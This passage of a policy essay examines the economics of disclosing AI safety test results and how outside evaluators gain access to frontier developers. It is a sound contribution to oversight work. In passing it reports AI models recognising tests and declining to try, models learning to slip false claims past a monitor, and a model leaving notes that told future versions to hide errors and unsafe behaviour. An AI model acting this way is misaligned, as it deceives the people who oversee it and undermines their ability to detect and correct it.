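The audience also has to agree on what counts as good news. In Milgrom's sales example, every buyer prefers higher quality. But a high score for finding software flaws alarms a regulator and may attract a security firm that wants to buy the model. The people with the most to lose may not be customers, such as the patients of a hospital that a criminal uses a model to attack. Customers who don't expect to be harmed have little reason to pay less for a riskier model, so the developer loses almost nothing by staying silent, even if everyone correctly guesses that the model is risky.

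Readers also have limited time. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can absorb only some of a seller's findings, the seller will present the most favourable ones. A rational buyer expects this and assumes that every hidden finding is no better than the worst one shown. So if a developer has 200 test results and a reader has time for ten, both can behave as the theory predicts and the reader will still know very little about the other 190.

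Grossman himself noted a situation in which a disclosure law seems useful, when a product can go wrong in so many ways that the buyer doesn't know what to ask. His example was a house with hidden defects. Advanced AI fits this description well. A hospital buying a model might ask whether it gives accurate medical advice, but probably wouldn't ask whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

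Milgrom assumed that the buyer can verify the seller's claim to have reported everything they know. He suggested that later work could relax this assumption by making it uncertain how much evidence the seller has.

### Silence when some developers have not looked

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that investors can't be sure a silent manager has a forecast, so managers with bad news can be mistaken for managers with no news.

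The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose each model has a true safety score, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Half of developers have tested their models and know their scores, while the other half have not tested. Outsiders can't tell which developers have tested, but they can verify any score a developer publishes.

Let $t$ be the score that outsiders assume for a developer that publishes nothing. A developer that knows its score will publish if the score is above $t$ and stay silent if it is below. To find $t$, take the average score of everyone who is silent:

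- Half of all developers haven't tested, and their average score is $1/2$.
- A further share, $t/2$, have tested and found a score below $t$. Their average score is also $t/2$, halfway between 0 and $t$.

If outsiders reason correctly, $t$ must equal the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

$$t=\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac t2\cdot\frac t2}{\frac12+\frac t2}=\frac{1+t^2}{2(1+t)}$$

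Multiplying out gives $t^2+2t-1=0$, and the positive solution is $t=\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41.

Out of 100 developers, about 29 publish their scores and 71 say nothing. Of those 71, 50 have no results and about 21 are hiding bad ones. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they treat every silent developer as if its score were 0.41. This helps a developer that knows its score is 0.05, but hurts the developers that never tested, whose models average 0.5.

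The threshold falls as testing becomes more common. If a share $p$ of developers have tested, the same calculation gives

$$t=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

When 90% of developers are informed, the informed ones stay silent only if their scores are below about 0.24. When 99% are informed, that cutoff falls to about 0.09. As $p$ approaches 1, Dye's result approaches Grossman's. Anything that makes a test routine, such as an industry standard, therefore makes its results harder to hide.

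Developers may also avoid testing when a missing result doesn't count against them. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) analyses a market in which an intermediary sells tests to the owner of an asset. In one possible equilibrium, nobody pays for a test, and buyers infer nothing from a missing result and offer the average price. No single owner then has a reason to start testing. Similarly, if hardly any AI developers test for a particular danger, that could continue for a long time without any of them having acted suspiciously.

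Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found the same kind of hiding in a model of dangerous products. They added that firms with no results would like to prove they have none, but that a private auditor can't reliably certify this. A government has a better chance, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. This is an advantage of a legal duty over voluntary disclosure, provided officials use those powers.

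Raising the penalty for withholding evidence may not be enough to make developers disclose it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if they catch him hiding what he knew about an asset. In the model, the seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of being caught go up, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. This effect is probably weak for AI, because the fines in the American state laws go to the state, not to customers.

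Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found more encouragingly that stricter law could be an efficient way to get information to investors. This was despite a side effect in their model, where the risk of a lawsuit for hiding bad news makes firms less inclined to announce good news because investors already find silence reassuring. The two papers model different markets, so a lawmaker can't assume that a bigger fine will lead to either more disclosure or less.

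### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A disclosure duty makes it illegal to hide a bad test result, but a developer can comply by not running the test. Suppose a private test costs $2 million, and the developer expects it to reveal faults that are cheap to fix and worth $5 million to the company to repair. Without a disclosure duty, the test yields a net gain of $3 million, so the developer runs it.

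Now suppose the law requires publication. The developer sees a 30% chance of a result bad enough to cost it $40 million in delays, lost customers and lawsuits. That adds an expected cost of $12 million, so the test now loses $9 million on average (5 − 2 − 12), and the developer stops testing. The public gets no report, and the faults that the developer would otherwise have fixed in private remain.

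The $12 million is also hard for lawmakers to remove, because much of it comes from disclosure working as intended. The public wants a dangerous model to lose customers or launch late, and fear of those outcomes makes the developer reluctant to look for dangerous capabilities.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." If disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers assume that a law-abiding seller who says nothing hasn't tested, so a seller can avoid testing without making buyers suspect a bad result.

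Polinsky and Shavell added a cost of testing that differs between firms. They found that information is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure, because a firm that tests can keep a bad result to itself, and a firm that doesn't test suffers when customers suspect it of hiding something. A disclosure duty removes both reasons to test. In the simple case of linear demand, a firm under mandatory disclosure gains only half of what its information is worth to society, so too few firms test.

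They concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, but couldn't find a simple rule for which. Mandatory disclosure reveals the bad news firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and so reveals more good news. Their model differs from the AI case. Firms choose how carefully to make the product before they learn how dangerous it is, so a test never leads to a repair. If tests could lead to repairs, the loss of testing under mandatory disclosure would be more serious. But the model counts only harm to buyers, and counting harm to other people would make revealing bad news more valuable.

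Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to disclosure duties. He found that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, and that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, some of which does not make anything more valuable. If a disclosure duty reduces testing, that is therefore not always a loss. This argument is weaker for AI safety tests, because much of their benefit goes to people who never buy the model and whom the developer can't charge.

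If a duty to disclose results discourages testing, it probably discourages some tests much more than others. A developer can't avoid learning that its model writes excellent software, because it measures coding skill throughout development and uses the results to sell the product. It also learns something about the model's hacking ability this way. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or deceives the company's own staff bring in much less revenue and can produce very unwelcome results, so these are probably the tests that a disclosure duty would discourage. Some developers will run them anyway, because their staff insist on it or because they fear an accident more than the publicity.

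Strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm its product causes however careful it was, would in theory remove the incentive to withhold evidence or avoid producing it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent under strict liability. Customers don't need to know the risk because they know they will be fully compensated, and the firm wants to know it to set the right price. But this only works if the company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion has no financial reason to distinguish between an accident that does $100 billion of damage and one that does $1 trillion.

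### Adding a duty to test

The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure, as the EU does for its most advanced category of models. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make firms disclose everything they find, but they doubt whether officials know enough to regulate testing that well.

In the example above, a developer loses $9 million by running the test and nothing by skipping it. A duty to test would change the developer's decision only if the expected penalty for skipping exceeded $9 million. If the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine has to be more than $36 million. Even if they caught every offender, it would have to be more than $9 million, and the American state laws set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

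Even a large enough penalty may not lead the developer to run a good test. Suppose the developer can run a cursory test for $0.5 million. The test would lead to repairs worth only $1 million, but it would rarely reveal anything alarming, so disclosure would add an expected cost of only $1 million. The table gives the developer's expected gain or loss from each choice, in millions of dollars, assuming an expected penalty of $10 million wherever one applies.

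| Rule | Thorough test | Cursory test | No test | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | +3 | +0.5 | 0 | Tests thoroughly |
| Duty to disclose results | −9 | −0.5 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| Duty to test and disclose | −9 | −0.5 | −10 | Runs the cursory test |
| Duty to test and disclose, with a penalty for cursory testing | −9 | −10.5 | −10 | Tests thoroughly |

Under the third rule, the developer publishes a clean result that is nearly worthless. This may be worse than publishing nothing, because it will reassure some readers. Only the fourth rule results in a thorough test, and it requires someone who can tell whether a test is thorough.

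Regulators find it difficult to specify the right tests even for simple products. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A regulator can specify only the tests it has thought of. This is a bigger problem for AI, because developers discover new capabilities much faster than bicycle manufacturers discover new ways for brakes to fail.

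Developers who choose their own tests may choose ones that reveal little. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) argues that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard for passing. A developer's statement that its model is below the company's own danger threshold is essentially a pass/fail result. A law could make that result more informative by requiring the developer to disclose the score, the number of attempts and the method, even if the developer still designs the test.

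Lawmakers could also try to make disclosure less costly. The developer in the example would keep testing as long as disclosure added less than $3 million to its expected costs. Filing results confidentially could avoid much of the bad publicity and some of the lawsuits, but it wouldn't remove the risk that an official reads the filing and delays the launch.

### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is an example of a duty to disclose without a duty to test. A company that wants to manufacture a new chemical in the United States has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance and hand over the health and environmental data it has. The act did not require companies to produce any data for the notice.

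The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that, by the EPA's estimate, only about 15% of companies' notices to the agency about new chemicals included health or safety test data. Most had no test data of any type. EPA staff often had to predict a chemical's dangers by comparing its structure with those of previously tested chemicals.

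This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the duty discouraged testing. Companies file the notice before they have earned anything from the chemical, and many might have skipped expensive tests anyway. Nobody knows how many more tests they would have run if they could have kept the results secret. The figure does show that a duty to hand over existing data can leave a regulator with almost no data.

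There is stronger evidence that companies withheld data they already had. Another part of the act requires them to tell the EPA promptly when they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered to limit penalties for companies that submitted overdue reports, and it received more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some companies may have misunderstood what counted as a substantial risk, but misunderstanding alone can't easily explain that many submissions.

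In the most famous case, DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle EPA claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. This included evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont didn't admit liability. The authorities had gone without the evidence for about two decades, so even an enforceable duty to disclose, with a substantial penalty, can fail for a long time if nobody outside the company knows that a result exists.

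Congress strengthened the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA now has to make a finding about the risk of each new chemical before manufacture can begin, and it can order tests if it has too little information. Companies still don't have to test before they file. European law required a basic set of tests for most new chemicals from the early 1980s. This produced more data, but in 2001 the European Commission concluded that the system had held back innovation, partly because chemicals already on the market escaped the same tests. A heavy testing duty for new AI models could similarly encourage developers to present a new model as an update to an old one.

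The original chemical law resembles the American reporting duty of 2023, which also covered only the tests a company had chosen to run. But the EPA received many hundreds of notices a year, often for chemicals with small markets. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they can easily afford to test them. The regulator's lack of expertise may be a bigger problem with AI. Toxicologists have standard protocols for animal studies and can estimate a chemical's effects from its structure, but nobody can estimate a model's dangerous capabilities from its architecture.

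### Clinical trials

Drug companies must run trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve a new drug, and the FDA sees the results whether they are good or bad. Doctors used to see much less of this evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and researchers published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only three appeared as the FDA had judged them.

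Unravelling did not work here because most doctors had no practical way of knowing that the missing trials existed. If it had worked, doctors would have assumed that those trials had failed, and companies would have gained nothing by leaving them out. Instead, a doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, when the true figure was 51%.

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and generally to report the results within a year of completing the main measurements. Registration deals with Dye's problem because outsiders can see that a trial took place and that its results are overdue.

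Compliance has still been poor. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and either on time or late for 64%. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it hadn't fined anyone by the time of the study.

Strategic withholding can't be the whole explanation. Drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, although they usually have more money at stake. Many universities probably just neglected the paperwork. An AI developer busy with a launch could do the same, so a disclosure law has to deal with carelessness as well as concealment. A small fine that the authorities collect may do more good than a large one they never impose.

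A duty to publish results is unlikely to deter a drug company from running the trials it needs for approval, since it can't sell the drug without them. An American AI developer can release a model without passing any official test, so it has more freedom to avoid tests whose results it would have to disclose. Drug trials are also hard to conceal because patients, hospitals and ethics boards know about them, whereas a developer can test a model on its own servers over a weekend with perhaps only a few employees knowing.

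A public register of tests for dangerous capabilities would make missing results easier to notice. Developers would have to enter each test and its method before running it, then report the outcome by a deadline. But a developer could run tests privately first and register only those it expected to pass. This is easier for AI developers than for drug companies, because a trial with a thousand patients is expensive to rehearse, while most AI tests can be repeated as often as the developer likes.

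## What evaluators are allowed to see

Even with a public register of tests, someone has to judge whether the tests were good and what they missed. An outside evaluator can judge this only from what the developer lets it see. Evaluators have usually been allowed to send questions to a model for a few days before its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies, on very different terms.

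### From the finished model to the company's files

Suppose a new model tries 20 times to break into a test network and fails every time. An evaluator who can only query the finished model learns that a customer using similar methods would probably fail too, but not whether the model lacked the skill or refused. An evaluator who has to wait for the public release and use an ordinary account is even worse off, because request limits may rule out a statistically meaningful result, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

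Access to a version with fewer safeguards lets evaluators tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. The developer can provide a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and switch off the filters that block dangerous answers. If this version breaks into a network in 8 of 20 attempts, the model has the skill, and only the safeguards keep the public from using it. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, describes this access as the least a developer should share. METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation it published in June.

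If the helpful-only version also fails all 20 times, the model's written reasoning may show why. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. An evaluator with the raw text may find that the model planned a sensible attack but made a small error near the end, which suggests that it will soon succeed. The text may instead show that the model recognized the test and decided not to try. METR also had the raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol.

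Earlier checkpoints show whether the model could do more before the last stage of training. If the version from three weeks earlier broke in on six of 20 attempts, something in those three weeks either removed the skill or taught the model not to use it. OpenAI has supported tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The company said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. However, a single early checkpoint mainly gives evaluators a head start. To trace how a behaviour developed, they need a series of checkpoints, ideally ones they choose themselves.

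Fine-tuning, or briefly training the model further on selected examples, lets an evaluator find out which skills a determined person could restore. If 500 examples of successful break-ins are enough to raise the success rate from zero to 12 in 20, the model was already close to having the skill. This matters most if someone might steal the weights or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model. Evaluators have wanted this kind of access for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement about GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of. The center said that reliably judging the model's risky capabilities would require experiments on the final version, including fine-tuning by the center itself. More than three years later, the access that METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol included the final version but no fine-tuning.

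Developers who publish a model's weights let anyone fine-tune it. METR could therefore evaluate models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But outsiders get this access only after the model's release, when it is too late to prevent it.

Internal records and conversations with staff show evaluators what the company knew and did, which they can't learn from the model. This access is the most direct way to discover a danger that the developer found and kept to itself. For example, training logs might show that the model once broke into a network, an incident the developer left out of its safety report. Employees may also mention problems that the evaluator wouldn't have thought to ask about. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal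 documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues group these forms of access into three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it.

At the lowest access level, AL1, the evaluator has "black-box" access, meaning it can query the model and read the outputs, and gets minimal information about the model. The paper suggests this might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. At AL2, the evaluator has "grey-box" access, meaning a limited view of the model's internal workings, and gets substantial information. This might suit a significant jump in capability. AL3 adds "white-box" access, including fine-tuning and the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text), and provides comprehensive information. It is for models with a step-change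 in capability, or for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

A grey-box evaluator may be able to see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer ($0.999^{100}\approx0.90$). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.1% from a single query. The method works less well for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because the danger rarely depends on a single word.

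The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. It lists best practice, the state of the art and "other more innovative processes" as possible standards, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, a developer that offers only query access could sometimes comply. They add that the standards may change over time.

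Even deep access to a model doesn't prove that the developer has been honest. An evaluator might be allowed to fine-tune a model and still be unable to confirm that customers will get the same one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a separate scale for how much confidence an audit deserves, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety.

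They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, which gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, AAL-4, and they consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. If they are right, even the best evaluation today cannot rule out that the developer has misled the evaluator.

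### How much time evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues classify evaluators' time with a model as no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. However, the developer has to assign staff to support the work for longer and may have to delay the launch.

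Evaluators who stop early can miss how serious a flaw is. In 2025, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

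Deeper access also gives evaluators more to read. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator who can only query the model but has a month to do it may learn more about a narrow question than one who has the company's entire archive for a week.

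### Apollo's case against testing only the final checkpoint

Apollo Research argues that evaluating the final checkpoint won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works towards goals its developer didn't intend. It wants third parties to carry out "training-run assessments" that examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received for them, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

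Training records can help evaluators interpret a final model's test results. Suppose that in the third week of training a model falsely reports that it has finished some tasks. The developer starts penalising every false claim that its monitoring system catches, and by week six the model passes all its honesty tests. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to make false claims that the monitor misses, and the test results could look the same in both cases. With the training records, an evaluator can check what the monitor missed in week four and whether the model's reasoning ever mentioned the monitor.

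OpenAI has published findings that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who saw only the final model might not have thought to look for such notes.

Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it intends to carry out these assessments itself. Training records can also mislead, because a fault in an early checkpoint may really have disappeared by release, and reporting it could cause needless alarm. The records also contain much of what a rival would most like to copy. Still, the argument seems right for masked dangers, because if the final model can recognise a test, more tests of the same kind won't help much. The final checkpoint, preferably with fine-tuning, is still the best one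 for testing what an attacker could do with the released model.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In mid-October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and about the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. This is the highest of three tiers the company is developing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the third have similar publication rights and close to an employee's level of access. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

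OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the announcements at length, and Apollo's is the most detailed. OpenAI had already tried such an arrangement in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions of that pilot.

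| | OpenAI's summer pilot | OpenAI and Apollo | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | Four months | Not stated |
| Scope | The internal monitoring system | Whether models try to subvert their controls, for agreed claims, models and periods | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Off limits | Not stated in detail; escorts on site, and devices that never left the building | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
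| Employees | Some technical staff | Authorised staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Staff encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | METR's own assessments, with no veto |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose that it had | OpenAI can request them, including for supporting evidence; Apollo can explain their effect | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them publicly |

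Evaluators gained a good deal of freedom to publish in 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers of the summer pilot's summary couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything. But Apollo can tell readers when a redaction has weakened the support for a conclusion, and OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

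That promise is hard for outsiders to check, because nearly any embarrassing record from inside an AI company also contains something confidential. Even at Anthropic, METR can say it considers a redaction unjustified but can't reveal the text that would prove it. The public would learn of the disagreement and have to decide whom to believe.

Apollo's rule on conversations is even stricter. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a team ignored repeated warnings from a monitor in August, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what its employees have been saying.

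METR's November agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can query the relevant checkpoints and examine records of training and monitoring. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate and, in 2027, how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

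Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire also plans to publish findings, but its role is closer to technical help than to an audit.

Anthropic's arrangement is better for finding dangers that nobody suspected, because METR doesn't have to agree on the question with Anthropic first and anyone on the staff may give it a lead. But the ban on sharing model architecture leaves a gap, because architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning takes place in readable text, and so how well anyone can monitor it. NDTV reports that conflict over this kind of information, which is both valuable property and relevant to risk, was a main sticking point between evaluators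 and companies.

Six people also can't read everything, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. His objection also applies to the six people from Apollo, although their narrower task makes the number less of a problem.

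### Whether OpenAI kept its chief executive's promise

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. The critics understood this as a promise of access comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but concludes that they don't provide that level of access. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

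Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual evaluators and chooses which staff they may speak to. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI calls the scope of METR's work "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said evaluators also can't read the company's internal messages, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR's reporting. Evaluators may therefore miss concerns that engineers raised only in casual messages.

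OpenAI told NPR, according to Pravda.ru, that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI has a procedure for issuing statements about what evaluators learn informally. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

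The critics are right about the pledge. An employee can follow a suspicion from one team to another, while Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI's defence explains why it would start with a pilot, but not why it promised more in September. The agreements still allow much more than the usual few days of queries, and their most valuable term is probably METR's freedom to choose what it investigates within the training run.

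### The three dismissals

In early October, while OpenAI was still negotiating these contracts, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.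 He called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three fired researchers warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which adds that the company generally keeps employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the alleged offence was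 sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* says most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the conduct in enough detail for anyone to assess it, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed with METR the following month, though for a narrower assessment than METR wanted.

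Whatever the reason, the case shows employees that talking to an evaluator can end in a dispute over what they were allowed to share. Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois probably wouldn't help much, because they mainly cover disclosures to the authorities, and METR is a private organisation. Employees would be safer with a contract that states which subjects they may discuss with evaluators. OpenAI's approved list does this for the people on it, but it may make everyone else more reluctant to speak. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues seems more likely to produce candid conversations, provided the company honours it when an employee reveals something awkward.

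### What openness costs, and how to reduce the cost

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see, though the same reasons can serve as excuses.

Companies' main worry is trade secrets. CNA reports that they fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR has the most obvious opportunity, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Even without stealing a document, an evaluator who has seen a training method work at one company may reveal it by asking a question at the next. Charnock and colleagues note that even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

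Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened and supervised reading rooms. They would let a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site, and would require a cooling-off period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. For material too sensitive to share, they suggest AI-written summaries. These are riskier for the evaluator, who would have to trust that the AI had not left out anything embarrassing to the developer.

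Most of these measures slow the evaluator down. An escort and a locked-down laptop are a nuisance in a four-month project, but they could use up much of a four-day one. The developer's staff also have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison and standard terms to shorten negotiations. They suggest that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. But those assessments are often shallow, so they aren't strong evidence that companies would gain from deeper ones.

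Evaluators can also make dangerous discoveries. A report that explains exactly how a tester got past the filters on biological weapons would help a terrorist. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Apollo Research limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. Brundage and colleagues recommend redacted reports for the public and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. This would let someone outside the developer's management at least check whether the redactions were justified.

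A statement about redactions also helps. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of an Anthropic report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, was less reassuring, because METR said it hadn't reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. The law could require a statement about redactions with every evaluation, which would place almost no burden on the developer.

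The weights need the strongest protection, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Evaluators rarely need a copy. Under structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator fine-tunes or inspects the model through a controlled interface. More private methods include secure enclaves (protected hardware in which neither side sees the other's data) and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations.

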